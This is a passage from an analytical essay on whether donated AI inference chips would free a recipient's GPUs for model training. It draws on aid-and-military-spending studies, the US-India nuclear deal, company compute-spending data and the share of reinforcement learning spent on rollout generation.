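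Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler reached opposite conclusions at different times about whether aid raises military spending. In *War and military expenditure in developing countries and their consequences for development* (2006), Collier drew on their work from 2002 and reported that it did not. He had expected that it would, because aid frees money and governments like to spend some of their money on soldiers. He inferred that donors were successfully pressing recipients to hold military spending down.

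A year later, Collier and Hoeffler (2007), in *Unintended Consequences*, used data for 1960 to 1999 and concluded that aid was an important cause of military spending, and that it fuelled regional arms races because governments also respond to what their neighbours spend. The change came largely from how they handled the possibility that donors cut aid to a government that is arming itself, which would hide any tendency of aid to pay for arms. They used the part of aid that they could predict from a recipient's political, cultural and geographic closeness to the five largest donors. They then found that when aid rose by one percentage point of GDP, military spending rose by about 3.3%, for example from 3% of GDP to about 3.1%.

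Civitas' *How foreign aid exacerbates instability around the world* (2014) gives two more figures from their article: just over 11% of development aid ends up in military budgets, and this pays for 40% of African military spending. Both can be true because aid to Africa was large compared with its military budgets. A gift of inference chips could have a similarly disproportionate effect on training. If a country serves AI to millions of people but trains very little, moving a tenth of its serving GPUs to training could double the amount of training it does.

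Langlotz and Potrafke (2019), in *Does Development Aid Increase Military Expenditure?*, doubt that the method identifies a causal effect. The method works only if closeness to donors affects military spending through aid alone. But a government close to powerful donors may keep a smaller army because it expects them to defend it.

They tried another approach with data on 124 recipients from 1975 to 2012. Governments made up of many parties tend to spend more, including on aid, because each party wants its own projects paid for. So when a donor's coalition becomes more divided, the countries that regularly receive its aid should get more, for reasons unrelated to their armies. In the full sample, extra aid worth one percentage point of GDP raised military spending by up to 8%.

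That result depended almost entirely on Liberia, which went through two civil wars in the period and in 1994 spent about 30% of its GDP on the military while receiving aid worth 27% of GDP. Without Liberia, Langlotz and Potrafke found no reliable effect across all countries, though an effect remained among countries that both depended on aid and were prone to conflict. Kono and Montinola (2012), in *The Uses and Abuses of Foreign Aid*, had similarly found that aid raised military spending in autocracies but not in democracies. Langlotz and Potrafke have the same doubts about Kono and Montinola's method as about Collier and Hoeffler's.

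For a chip donor, the differences between countries matter more than the disagreement over the average. A government at risk of war has a strong use for freed money that the average recipient lacks. Likewise, the behaviour of twenty countries without a national programme to build frontier models would be a poor guide to how a country with one would respond to a gift of chips.

Aid studies may also understate the risk for chips, because money has more uses than GPUs do. A finance minister who saves $10 million on schools can spend it on roads, wages, debt, tax cuts or the army. A freed GPU can serve more users, train models, run scientific calculations or be rented out. The share of freed GPUs that goes to training could easily be larger than the share of freed aid money that goes to the army.

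### The US-India nuclear agreement

The civil nuclear agreement between the United States and India is the closest precedent because it also raised worries about a scarce physical input with a harmless use and a dangerous one. India had built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *Impact Of The U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal On India's Fissile Production Capacity* (Kimball, 2006) explains that India also refused to open all its nuclear facilities to international inspection, and that American law had long restricted nuclear trade with it for these reasons. India therefore depended heavily on its own uranium for both electricity and bombs.

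In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek to lift the restrictions. In return, India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect the civilian side. Under the separation plan of March 2006, India listed 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, as civilian. Six of the 14 were already subject to inspection under earlier supply agreements. India left its eight remaining power reactors off the civilian list, along with its fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume, and the reactors that made plutonium for its weapons.

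Inspection under such an agreement, known as safeguards, is mainly accounting. Inspectors check the operator's records against the fuel on site, and use seals and cameras to make sure nobody removes any between visits. India could use imported fuel only in safeguarded reactors. The arrangement was well suited to keeping foreign uranium out of Indian bombs, but it did not restrict uranium from India's own mines.

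*Fissile Materials in South Asia and the Implications of the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006) analysed how much material for weapons India could make and how the deal might change this. It responded to a concern that the separation plan would let India expand production rapidly. The Belfer Center's *The India-US Nuclear Deal*, a set of slides on the same research, describes how India might be able to use all of its own uranium for military purposes, because it could import the fuel for its civilian reactors.

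A simplified example with invented tonnages shows how this would work. Suppose a country mines 300 tonnes of uranium a year. Its weapons programme takes 50 tonnes, and the other 250 go to power reactors that need 400 to run at full power. The country then places some of those reactors under safeguards and imports 250 tonnes a year to run them at full power. The remaining reactors need only 150 tonnes from the mines, which leaves 150 tonnes available for the weapons programme, three times as much as before.

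Of the 250 imported tonnes, 150 generate electricity that the country previously went without. The other 100 replace domestic uranium, which becomes available for weapons. Each tonne of natural uranium yields a little less than 1 kilogram of weapons-grade plutonium if operators remove the fuel from the reactor early. At roughly 5 kilograms per warhead, the extra 100 tonnes would be enough for about 18 warheads a year. Inspectors could account for all the imported fuel at the safeguarded reactors and find nothing wrong, as would inspectors at the ministry that moved its GPUs to training.

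#### Tellis's reply

Tellis (2006), in *Atoms for War?*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that this criticism rested on two false assumptions: that India wanted the largest arsenal its resources would allow, and that a shortage of natural uranium had been holding it back.

He argued that India had enough uranium for its power stations and its weapons. But Robert Einhorn, an arms-control expert at CSIS, a Washington think tank, told Congress in April 2006 that the deal gave India access to "desperately needed uranium on the world market". Both could be right, because a country with plenty of ore in the ground can still run short during the years it takes to open a mine and build the mill that processes the ore. Imports would then free domestic uranium for weapons until the new mines opened, and would make much less difference afterwards.

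The same distinction applies to chips. If a state expects to make or buy all the GPUs it wants in three years, a gift increases its training for about three years. If the state faces a permanent limit, the increase lasts as long as the donated chips remain useful.

Tellis also argued that the agreement would not affect India's capacity to produce weapons-grade plutonium. Uranium becomes plutonium only inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant must then separate the plutonium from the used fuel. If a country's weapons reactors and reprocessing plants are already fully occupied, another 100 tonnes of uranium will not increase its plutonium output. Some of India's unsafeguarded power reactors could in principle have produced weapons-grade plutonium too, but they would have needed new fuel far more often, and the reprocessing plants would have had much more used fuel to handle.

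This objection is strong when something else is scarcer than the resource the gift frees up. A country with idle GPUs but no engineers who can keep a large training run going will gain little from more GPUs. But such a shortage is often temporary, and a government with 10,000 newly spare GPUs has a good reason to fix it.

Another point in Tellis's favour is that a weapons programme needs much less uranium than a fleet of power stations. In the example, the country could have doubled the uranium for its weapons at any time by taking 50 tonnes from its power reactors and accepting less electricity. The imports let it do so with less loss of electricity. A government that puts weapons ahead of everything else would already have taken the uranium it wanted, so the imports would only give it more electricity. Similarly, the ministry could always have trained on its GPUs by taking the chatbot offline.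 A gift makes the most difference to a government that wants both uses enough to have been giving up some of each.

#### Capacity and intentions

Tellis's claim that India did not want the largest possible arsenal answers only the most extreme version of the criticism. India might increase production moderately and still end up with more warheads than it would have had without imported fuel. The slides on Mian and colleagues' work are more cautious about intentions, referring to India's considerable capability to make weapons-grade material outside safeguards, "should it choose to do so".

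Much of the dispute was about whether to judge the agreement by what India could do or by what it was likely to do. Tellis had good reason to consider intentions, since India had never built as many weapons as it could have. But reactors last for decades, and a government's intentions can change after an election or a war. Accelerators become outdated in a few years, so a chip donor can give more weight to what the recipient wants now. Even so, interest in training frontier models can also grow quickly.

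Tellis also replied to critics who said the deal broke the NPT, which forbids the recognised nuclear powers from helping other countries make nuclear weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), he argued that the treaty permits cooperation on safeguarded facilities, and that the critics' reasoning would rule out all trade with India. Any trade makes India richer, he said, and so "would inevitably free up some domestic Indian resources" for its weapons programme.

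He is right that an indirect benefit to a weapons programme can't be enough to condemn a transaction, since that would rule out even selling India wheat. But the size of the benefit matters, and it is much smaller for wheat than for uranium. India could already grow or buy wheat, and it could not use the money it saved on wheat to buy uranium from suppliers who refused to sell. Imported uranium would free more of India's own uranium, which the critics believed was scarce, for weapons. For the same reason, selling laptops to a country that can't import enough GPUs is much less of a concern than giving it chips that take over the work of its GPUs.

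#### No limit on production

The critics' complaint would have been much weaker if India had also agreed to stop making fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium) for weapons, because the released uranium would then have had no military use. Mian points out in *Implications of the US-India Nuclear Deal* that the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China had all suspended such production, while India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea continued. The agreement neither required India to join the moratorium nor capped its production. Einhorn told Congress that India had kept "complete freedom to continue and expand production".

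India did give up the option of making weapons plutonium in the eight reactors it newly placed under safeguards, which reduced how much it could have produced by turning its whole nuclear industry to military use. This mattered less if India never intended to use those reactors for weapons, or had enough others. A state that promised to use certain GPUs permanently for serving would make a similar concession, and its value would likewise depend on the GPUs left outside the promise. A training cap, like a limit on fissile material, would instead apply to the dangerous activity wherever it took place.

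Some American officials accepted the possible military benefit as part of the deal. The Arms Control Association quotes one who said that the aim of the wider partnership was "to help India become a major world power", and that Washington fully understood the military implications. A donor of chips might similarly accept an increase in an ally's AI training. The substitution effect counts against a gift only to the extent that the donor objects to the recipient doing more training.

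#### What the later record can show

It is hard to settle the argument by looking at India's arsenal since suppliers lifted their restrictions in 2008, because India doesn't publish how much plutonium it makes or how many warheads it has. Outside analysts start from the power of its military reactors, estimate how much of the time those reactors ran, calculate the plutonium this would have produced, and divide by an assumed amount per warhead. A small change in the assumed operating time can change the result by several warheads a year.

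By these estimates, the arsenal has kept growing, typically by several warheads a year. So the agreement did not stop India from making weapons, and nobody expected it to. The estimates can't show how much of the growth, if any, came from imported fuel, because the arsenal was already growing before 2008 and India has opened new uranium mines since. To isolate the effect, an analyst would need to know how many warheads India would have built without the agreement.

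The gradual pace fits Tellis's view that India doesn't want as many weapons as possible, but it fits a shortage of reactors or reprocessing plants equally well. A constant number of warheads wouldn't prove that the agreement had no effect either, since India could store the released uranium, or the plutonium made from it, and build the weapons later. Counting the frontier models trained in a country before and after a gift of chips would be similarly inconclusive, because companies everywhere are training more and an increase would be likely even if the gift released no GPUs.

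### How fuel differs from chips

Reactors consume their fuel, so imported uranium frees domestic uranium for other uses only while deliveries continue. If they stop, the power stations must eventually go back to domestic uranium or reduce their output. India sought a reserve of imported fuel partly to protect itself against such a cutoff. A single shipment of chips, however, can handle the ministry's inference for several years, so the donor has no deliveries to withhold if it learns that the ministry has begun training models.

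However, chips lose their usefulness much faster than uranium, which can be stored indefinitely. The released GPUs fall behind newer ones, and the donated chips may become outdated even sooner. If the ministry has model-specific chips and its users come to expect a better model, it may have to move some of its GPUs from training back to inference. A donor that supplies new model-specific chips every year or two would regain some of a fuel supplier's leverage.

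A warhead also tends to stay useful longer than a trained model. Plutonium decays so slowly that each year's production adds to a permanent stock, and a warhead made from released uranium is as destructive decades later if its owner maintains it. A trained model also remains after the GPUs return to serving, and its owner can easily copy it, but a model that was at the frontier when the ministry trained it may be ordinary two years later. The effect of a short release of GPUs may therefore depend largely on whether it comes at a critical time.

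A GPU's use is also much easier to change than a reactor's. To switch a power reactor to making weapons-grade plutonium, a country must change the fuel several times as often and find a plant that can reprocess it, and both leave physical traces that inspectors or intelligence agencies might notice. A GPU can switch from serving to training in the time it takes to load different software. The recipient could train at night, when fewer people use the chatbot, and return every GPU to serving in the morning.

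## How much serving capacity a recipient could move to training

A gift of inference chips can release only GPUs that would otherwise be serving. If the ministry had been training on 700 of its 1,000 H100s and running the chatbot on the other 300, even an enormous gift would release no more than 300. This ceiling depends on how much of the recipient's computing goes to serving and how much of that serving the gifted chips can take over. There are no good public figures for whole countries, but a few AI companies have disclosed enough to give a rough idea.

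### What AI companies spend on serving

At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI calculated this from the 1.9 gigawatts of power that OpenAI said its data centres had, by working out how many Nvidia chips of each generation that would run. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. A gift of inference chips to OpenAI could therefore have freed at most around 870,000 H100-equivalents from inference.

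Epoch AI has also broken down the spending of three other developers. The last column shows each company's inference spending as a share of its total spending on computing.

| Company and period | Training and research | Serving | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

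The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai are the most reliable because both Chinese companies had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Anthropic's figures are less direct because they come from press reports of the company's own projections of $4.5 billion in revenue for the year and a 40% gross margin. Epoch AI treated the other 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, as the cost of inference, and it calls the result somewhat speculative. If that 60% also covered other costs, such as customer support, the true serving share was lower.

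Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows that it spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of this went to serving customers. That share seems to have fallen from 40% while sales were rising very fast, though some of the drop may come from differences in how it was calculated. OpenAI's share rose between 2024 and 2025. A donor therefore can't assume that the share of a company's computing used for serving rises steadily as it gains users.

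The amount of computing this share represents can still grow quickly. A third of $8.9 billion is about $3 billion, so Anthropic may have spent more on serving in those six months than in all of 2025. Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's total spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone.

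At the other extreme, Z.ai would have increased its computing for training and research by only 5% if it had moved all of its serving to gifted chips. At an assumed price of $2 per hour for an H100, its spending on serving would have been enough to rent about 1,000 H100s, and MiniMax's about 2,900.

### Why spending is an imperfect guide to chips

All these shares, including OpenAI's, are shares of spending, and companies pay very different prices for the same amount of computing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes Anthropic as saying that computing it buys on short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals. If a company rents expensive short-term capacity to serve a rush of new users, serving will make up a larger share of its computing bill than of the chips it uses.

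The error could be large. If Anthropic had paid twice as much per unit of computing for serving as for research in 2025, the 40% of spending that went to serving would have bought only about 25% of its capacity. If it had paid half as much, the share would have been about 57%. Differences of this size do occur. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent about 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025, yet according to an OpenAI memo it had about three quarters as much data centre power. Anthropic's heavy use of cheaper chips from Google and Amazon and a burst of growth late in the year may each explain part of the gap.

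A developer also can't reassign every chip that runs its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's model Claude through their own cloud services, which accounted for roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025. Epoch AI points out that the developer may have no control over how the cloud company uses those chips. If they are excluded, Anthropic could have moved about 30% of its computing from serving to research, instead of about 40%.

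Finally, some of what companies record as research spending pays for inference done as part of training.

### From companies to countries

The five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest probably went to smaller developers, open models, image and sound generation, biology and robotics, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social networks.

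A country's serving share may be quite different from that of its best-known AI company, because a developer working on its next model uses a lot of its computing capacity for research, while a bank that uses a finished model may do no training at all. Suppose a country has one developer with 10,000 GPUs, 20% of which are used for serving, and banks, hospitals and shops with another 10,000, 90% of which are used for serving. The national serving share is then 55%.

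Some of that serving could not move to the donated chips. Outside estimates suggest that about half of Meta's AI computing in 2025 went to choosing what to show people on services such as Instagram. Meta does this with its own large models, and a chip that runs a chatbot could not take over that work.

Cloud companies make it harder to measure the maximum serving capacity a country could move to training. Google says that about half of its AI computing in 2025 went to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and sells access to Google's own models. Customers who rent chips decide whether to use them for training or serving. If cloud companies own most of a country's GPUs, the government may not know how many are serving models, let alone be able to move them to training.

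Some of a country's computing capacity may also be abroad. eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* (2026) cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models on Nvidia GPUs in South-East Asian data centres. A gift wouldn't free those GPUs for training, because they are already used for it. But if a Chinese company also rented GPUs in Malaysia to serve its users, it could move that serving to chips given to China and train on the rented GPUs for as long as the rules allowed. Counting only chips inside China would therefore understate how much serving capacity could move to training.

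Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Nanos and colleagues believe that 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. At the ratio of computing to power that Epoch AI uses for a mixed set of Nvidia chips, that would be roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. A donor who relied on official import figures could badly underestimate how many GPUs a gift might free for training.

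Most countries have little or no serving capacity to move to training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. The survey divides the world into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips suited to inference, and a "Compute Desert" with no GPUs. Gomes also cites an estimate that the United States has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%.

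A Compute Desert has almost no serving capacity to move to training. In the Compute South, nearly every GPU may be used for serving, so a country could move a large share of its chips to training, but it has few of them and they are poorly suited to large training runs. The survey covers only public clouds, so it would miss a cluster owned by an army or a university. A donor would have to ask about those separately.

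### Which work can move

A company that sells its own model can't easily move its customers to a chip with another model built into it. Anthropic's customers pay for Claude, and a chip like Taalas's HC1 could serve them only if Anthropic gave Claude's weights to the chip's maker, which it is unlikely to do for the sake of a gift. Open models are easier to build into chips because anyone can download their weights. A donor could order chips with one of DeepSeek's open models built in, and a country that mostly ran open models could move far more of its serving to them. But the chips would soon be out of date, since DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and had released V4.1 by October.

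Long requests are difficult for a chip with little memory. DeepSeek published figures for two hours of its own traffic on 1 December 2026, and the average request contained about 98,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek had already processed most of this text in earlier requests and stored the results. *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), gives the stored share as 97.2%, which leaves fewer than 3,000 new tokens per request. Without room to store those results, a system would have to process about 36 times as much text to give the same answers. Inference chips with little memory are therefore better at taking over short questions than work on long documents or software projects.

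The donated chips will probably generate text fast enough. DeepSeek's system produced about 138 tokens per second for each request, and HC1 is more than a hundred times faster on its much smaller model. Location may matter more, because a voice assistant has to reply within a fraction of a second, and chips in one national data centre may not suit users with slow connections. Hospitals may have to keep patients' records on their own premises, and an intelligence agency would probably refuse to run its work on hardware from a foreign government. The recipient can't move the GPUs that do such work to training unless it trusts the new chips and can install them at the same sites.

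The age of the GPUs that a company or state uses to serve users depends partly on how fast its computing capacity is growing. OpenAI's capacity more than quadrupled during 2025, so over three quarters of what it had in December had been added that year. Even if all its older chips were serving users, more than half of its serving capacity was new that year. A gift to such a company would free modern GPUs for training. A state that export controls have cut off from new chips is more likely to be serving users on old ones.

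Released GPUs may also be scattered over several sites. They would then be little help with a training run like the one for Meta's Llama 3 405B, which used 16,000 connected H100s in 2024. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs, and it sees the same pattern at other developers. If released GPUs took over some of those experiments, the owner could use more of its large clusters for the final run.

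#### Busy days and quiet nights

At least one company appears to schedule training for when demand for serving is low. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. Axios does not report how much capacity is involved. If the report is right, some chips already switch between serving and training every day, and a company with that much practice would have little trouble moving GPUs to training once donated chips took over their serving work.

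This practice also lowers the maximum capacity a recipient could move to training, because GPUs that serve during the day may already train at night. Suppose the chatbot needs 1,000 H100s for twelve hours a day and 200 for the other twelve, and the ministry trains on the 800 idle ones overnight. Gifted chips that can do the work of 200 H100s would release 200 H100s for training around the clock. Chips that can do the work of another 800 would release 800 more, but only during the day, because those GPUs already train at night. In total, the gift could do the work of 1,000 H100s but would release an average of 600.

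The average slightly understates what the ministry gains, because the ministry can now keep one training run going on all 1,000 GPUs instead of shrinking or stopping it every morning when people start asking questions.

### Huawei chips for serving, Nvidia chips for training

China offers the closest thing to a natural experiment. Several of its developers have started serving users on Chinese chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend series, while still training on Nvidia's. China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, as saying that Chinese companies were still using "cutting-edge Nvidia chips to train their models". Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found signs of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in some of those models. The companies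 buy their Ascend chips, but purchased chips can free GPUs for training just as gifted ones can.

This division of work is recent. Chinese developers relied almost exclusively on Nvidia's software for both training and inference until DeepSeek released V4, according to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reported that DeepSeek still served most of its tokens on Western hardware in September 2025, and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. By December 2026, DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash.

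DeepSeek, a leading developer, took little more than a year to move from serving mostly on Western chips to serving a substantial amount on Chinese ones. It had to rework its code for basic calculations, communication between chips, memory use and task scheduling. It has now published that code, so the next company can skip some of the work. This is good evidence that unfamiliar chips can take over serving at scale, and that having to rework the software delays a move but doesn't prevent it.

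It is much weaker evidence that any Nvidia GPUs went to training as a result. DeepSeek's figures don't include the share of its traffic that runs on Ascend chips, or how it now uses the Nvidia GPUs that used to serve its users. The published code also supports Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek may be serving on both. If its traffic has grown by as much as the Ascend chips can handle, every Nvidia GPU that was serving users a year ago may still be doing so.

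The effect of the Ascend chips on DeepSeek's training depends more on what DeepSeek would have done without them than on whether particular GPUs moved from serving to training. If it would have bought or rented more Nvidia GPUs for serving, the Ascend chips left more Nvidia capacity for training, even if no GPU was switched. If it would have turned users away, the Ascend chips mainly increased the amount of serving.

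There is some evidence that Huawei's chips free DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs for training, and some that they let it serve more people. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek can't buy the computing it needs. That gives it a strong reason to save its Nvidia GPUs for training, where Huawei's chips have given it trouble. But without Huawei's chips, it may also have had no way to serve more people. When V4 came out, Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek expected to lower the price of the larger version once Huawei was making more Ascend 950s. Companies usually cut prices to attract more use, so DeepSeek evidently meant to use at least part of the new capacity for extra serving.

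The experiment is also getting harder to interpret, because Ascend chips can train. OODA Loop's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China's AI self-reliance* describes how a team that included Huawei used Ascend 910C chips for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's post-training, which follows the main training run. Huawei has also done the main run for a 505-billion-parameter model entirely on its older 910B chips, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). Quartz (2026) notes that Huawei's chips played some part in training V4 itself, though nobody outside the companies knows how large. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors he wants to train on more Chinese chips and expects Huawei to start delivering them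 as early as the fourth quarter of 2026.

A gift of inference chips to China could free Ascend chips from serving. That would have added little training capacity when Ascend chips were good only for serving, but it adds more as companies learn to train on them. There are also more of these chips than early estimates suggested. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 in 2025, about four times the number Heim mentioned in the debate over the H20.

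The number of Nvidia GPUs that a recipient could move from serving to training is probably falling. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028, so if the gift came later, fewer Nvidia GPUs would probably still be serving.

### When users are already waiting

A gift frees no GPUs for training if the recipient uses all of it to serve people it now turns away. Suppose the ministry's 1,000 H100s answer a million questions a day, and the public would ask 1.5 million if it could. The ministry could use a gift with the serving capacity of 400 H100s entirely on unanswered questions. If the gift had the capacity of 800, the ministry could answer all those questions with 500 H100s' worth and use the rest to free 300 of its own H100s for training. The displacement ratio, the share of the gift that replaces existing serving, would be zero in the first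 case and 37.5% in the second.

Shortages of this kind were common in 2026. Fortune reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices and limited customers' usage, and that Chinese developers had also raised prices and withdrawn unlimited subscriptions. Axios reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Epoch AI noted in May that the hourly price of a GPU had risen by about 30% that year.

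But a company that rations its users has decided how much of its computing they get. Anthropic limited its customers' usage while it was spending less than a third of its computing bill on serving them. It could have eased the shortage by doing less research, but chose not to. If it were given inference chips, it would probably use some of them to serve existing demand and free other chips for research. Waiting users are therefore a reason to expect a lower displacement ratio, but not zero.

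A government may choose differently from Anthropic. Anthropic can raise its prices when demand is too high, but a free public chatbot has to limit use in some other way, and ministers may be under pressure to shorten the queue first. A ministry with no interest in building models might use every new chip to answer questions, while one with an ambitious national training programme might leave the queue as it was and move serving capacity to training.

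Demand for serving can also grow. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to September 2026, according to Nolan. If demand for the ministry's chatbot tripled in a year, a gift that covered all of its serving at the start would cover a third by the end. The ministry would have to move GPUs back from training or let people wait. If it would have met the extra demand even without the gift, it would still have more GPUs for training because of the gift.

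## When running a model is part of training one

So far, gifted chips have affected training only by taking over work that GPUs did for users. They might also do some of the training work, because modern training includes a lot of inference. A chip that can't compute updates to a model's weights may still be able to generate the text that another chip uses to compute them.

### One cycle of reinforcement learning

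The clearest case is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Developers use it after pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from existing text. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in detail for a model with 106 billion parameters.

Each cycle starts with 256 problems, such as maths questions or bugs in a program. The current version of the model attempts each problem 16 times, for a total of 4,096 attempts, known as rollouts. Each rollout can be tens of thousands of tokens long. A grader then scores them. For maths, a program compares the final answer with the correct one, and for coding, it runs up to 15 tests.

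The training software next calculates each attempt's advantage, A = r − μ, where r is the attempt's score and μ is the mean score of the 16 attempts at the same problem. If four attempts are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25, so the right answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. A backward pass then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. The GPUs that did this send the new weights to the GPUs that generate rollouts, and the next cycle begins. For INTELLECT-3, a cycle took about 25 minutes.

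Only the update step changes the weights. Generating the rollouts is inference, and developers use the same software for it as for serving models to users. A recipient could therefore generate rollouts on donated chips and truthfully say that those chips had never changed a model's weights.

Much of this generation produces nothing useful. If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) trained the open model GLM-5 on coding tasks and found that it succeeded on every attempt at 55% of the problems, on average. The GPUs that updated the weights spent 74% of their time waiting for usable rollouts, even though half of the 256 GPUs were generating them. Extra inference chips would have sped up that run.

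### How much of the work is generation

Generating rollouts usually takes at least half of the time or the GPUs in reinforcement learning. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) report its share of the running time. Some developers generate rollouts and update weights on separate GPUs, as *OrchestrRL* (2026) describes, so the number of GPUs assigned to each job is a similar measure.

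| Source | Model size and task | Share for generation |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 32 billion parameters, maths and code | 91% of time for maths, 84% for code |
| Gao and colleagues | 8 and 32 billion, tasks with many steps | over 70% of time |
| *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* | 1.5 billion | at least 50% of time |
| Chen and colleagues | 235 billion, coding | 192 of 256 GPUs (75%) |
| Senghaas and colleagues | 106 billion, mixed tasks | 352 of 480 GPUs (73%) |
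| *OrchestrRL* | 14 billion, maths | 40 of 72 GPUs (56%) |

The share of time spent on generation depends heavily on the length of the answers. The figures from He and colleagues are for answers of up to 16,000 tokens. When they allowed 32,000 or more, generation took over 95% of the time. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49% with fairly short answers and 58% with longer ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) likewise found that an update takes about as long as generating its rollouts. The highest figures therefore apply to models that reason at length, but those are the models developers now most want to train.

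Generation's share of the time also overstates its share of the arithmetic. In one of He and colleagues' runs, the first GPU to finish its answers sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase while others completed longer ones. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so generation accounts for about a quarter of the arithmetic if the model trains on every token it writes. Chen and colleagues discarded 60% of the rollouts they started in their run with the 235-billion-parameter model. If those had been as long as the rest, generation's share of the arithmetic would have been about 45%.

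Generation is slow because memory limits the speed of decoding. Inference chips ease this limit, so they suit generation, the part of reinforcement learning that occupies the most GPUs.

### Inference in the rest of research

Developers also use inference outside the runs that produce their released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that those final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The Chinese companies' figures cover a year up to mid or late 2025.

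The estimates are rough, because Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently each company used its GPUs and what it paid for them. One family of models, Hailuo, accounts for much of MiniMax's figure, which falls to about 12% without it. But even a large error would leave most of the spending outside the final runs. That spending went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu don't estimate how much of it was for inference. The final runs also involve inference, because they include reinforcement learning.

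Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training. Before reinforcement learning, INTELLECT-3 trained on about 217 billion tokens from two public collections that contain reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. At the 17,000 tokens per second that Taalas reports for its HC1 chip, about 150 of the chips could write that much in a day. But the HC1 runs Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model than DeepSeek-R1, so its text would probably be of little use for training a strong model.

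Distillation is training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats the rollouts from a training run, which developers usually throw away, as another store of what the model learned, alongside its weights. A chip that runs a strong closed model could let the recipient distill that model without the donor being able to cut off access. If the model is already open, the recipient could have distilled it on its own GPUs, and the gift only makes this faster or cheaper.

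AI agents can also carry out research. Somala argues that more inference capacity would let more of them work in parallel, but that they would also need training capacity to run the experiments they design. He offers no measurements. If he is right, a ministry that ran research agents on donated chips while its GPUs were all busy with a chatbot would soon have many experiments it could not run. Moving the chatbot to some of the donated chips would free GPUs for those experiments and make the agents more useful.

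### Chips that can load new weights

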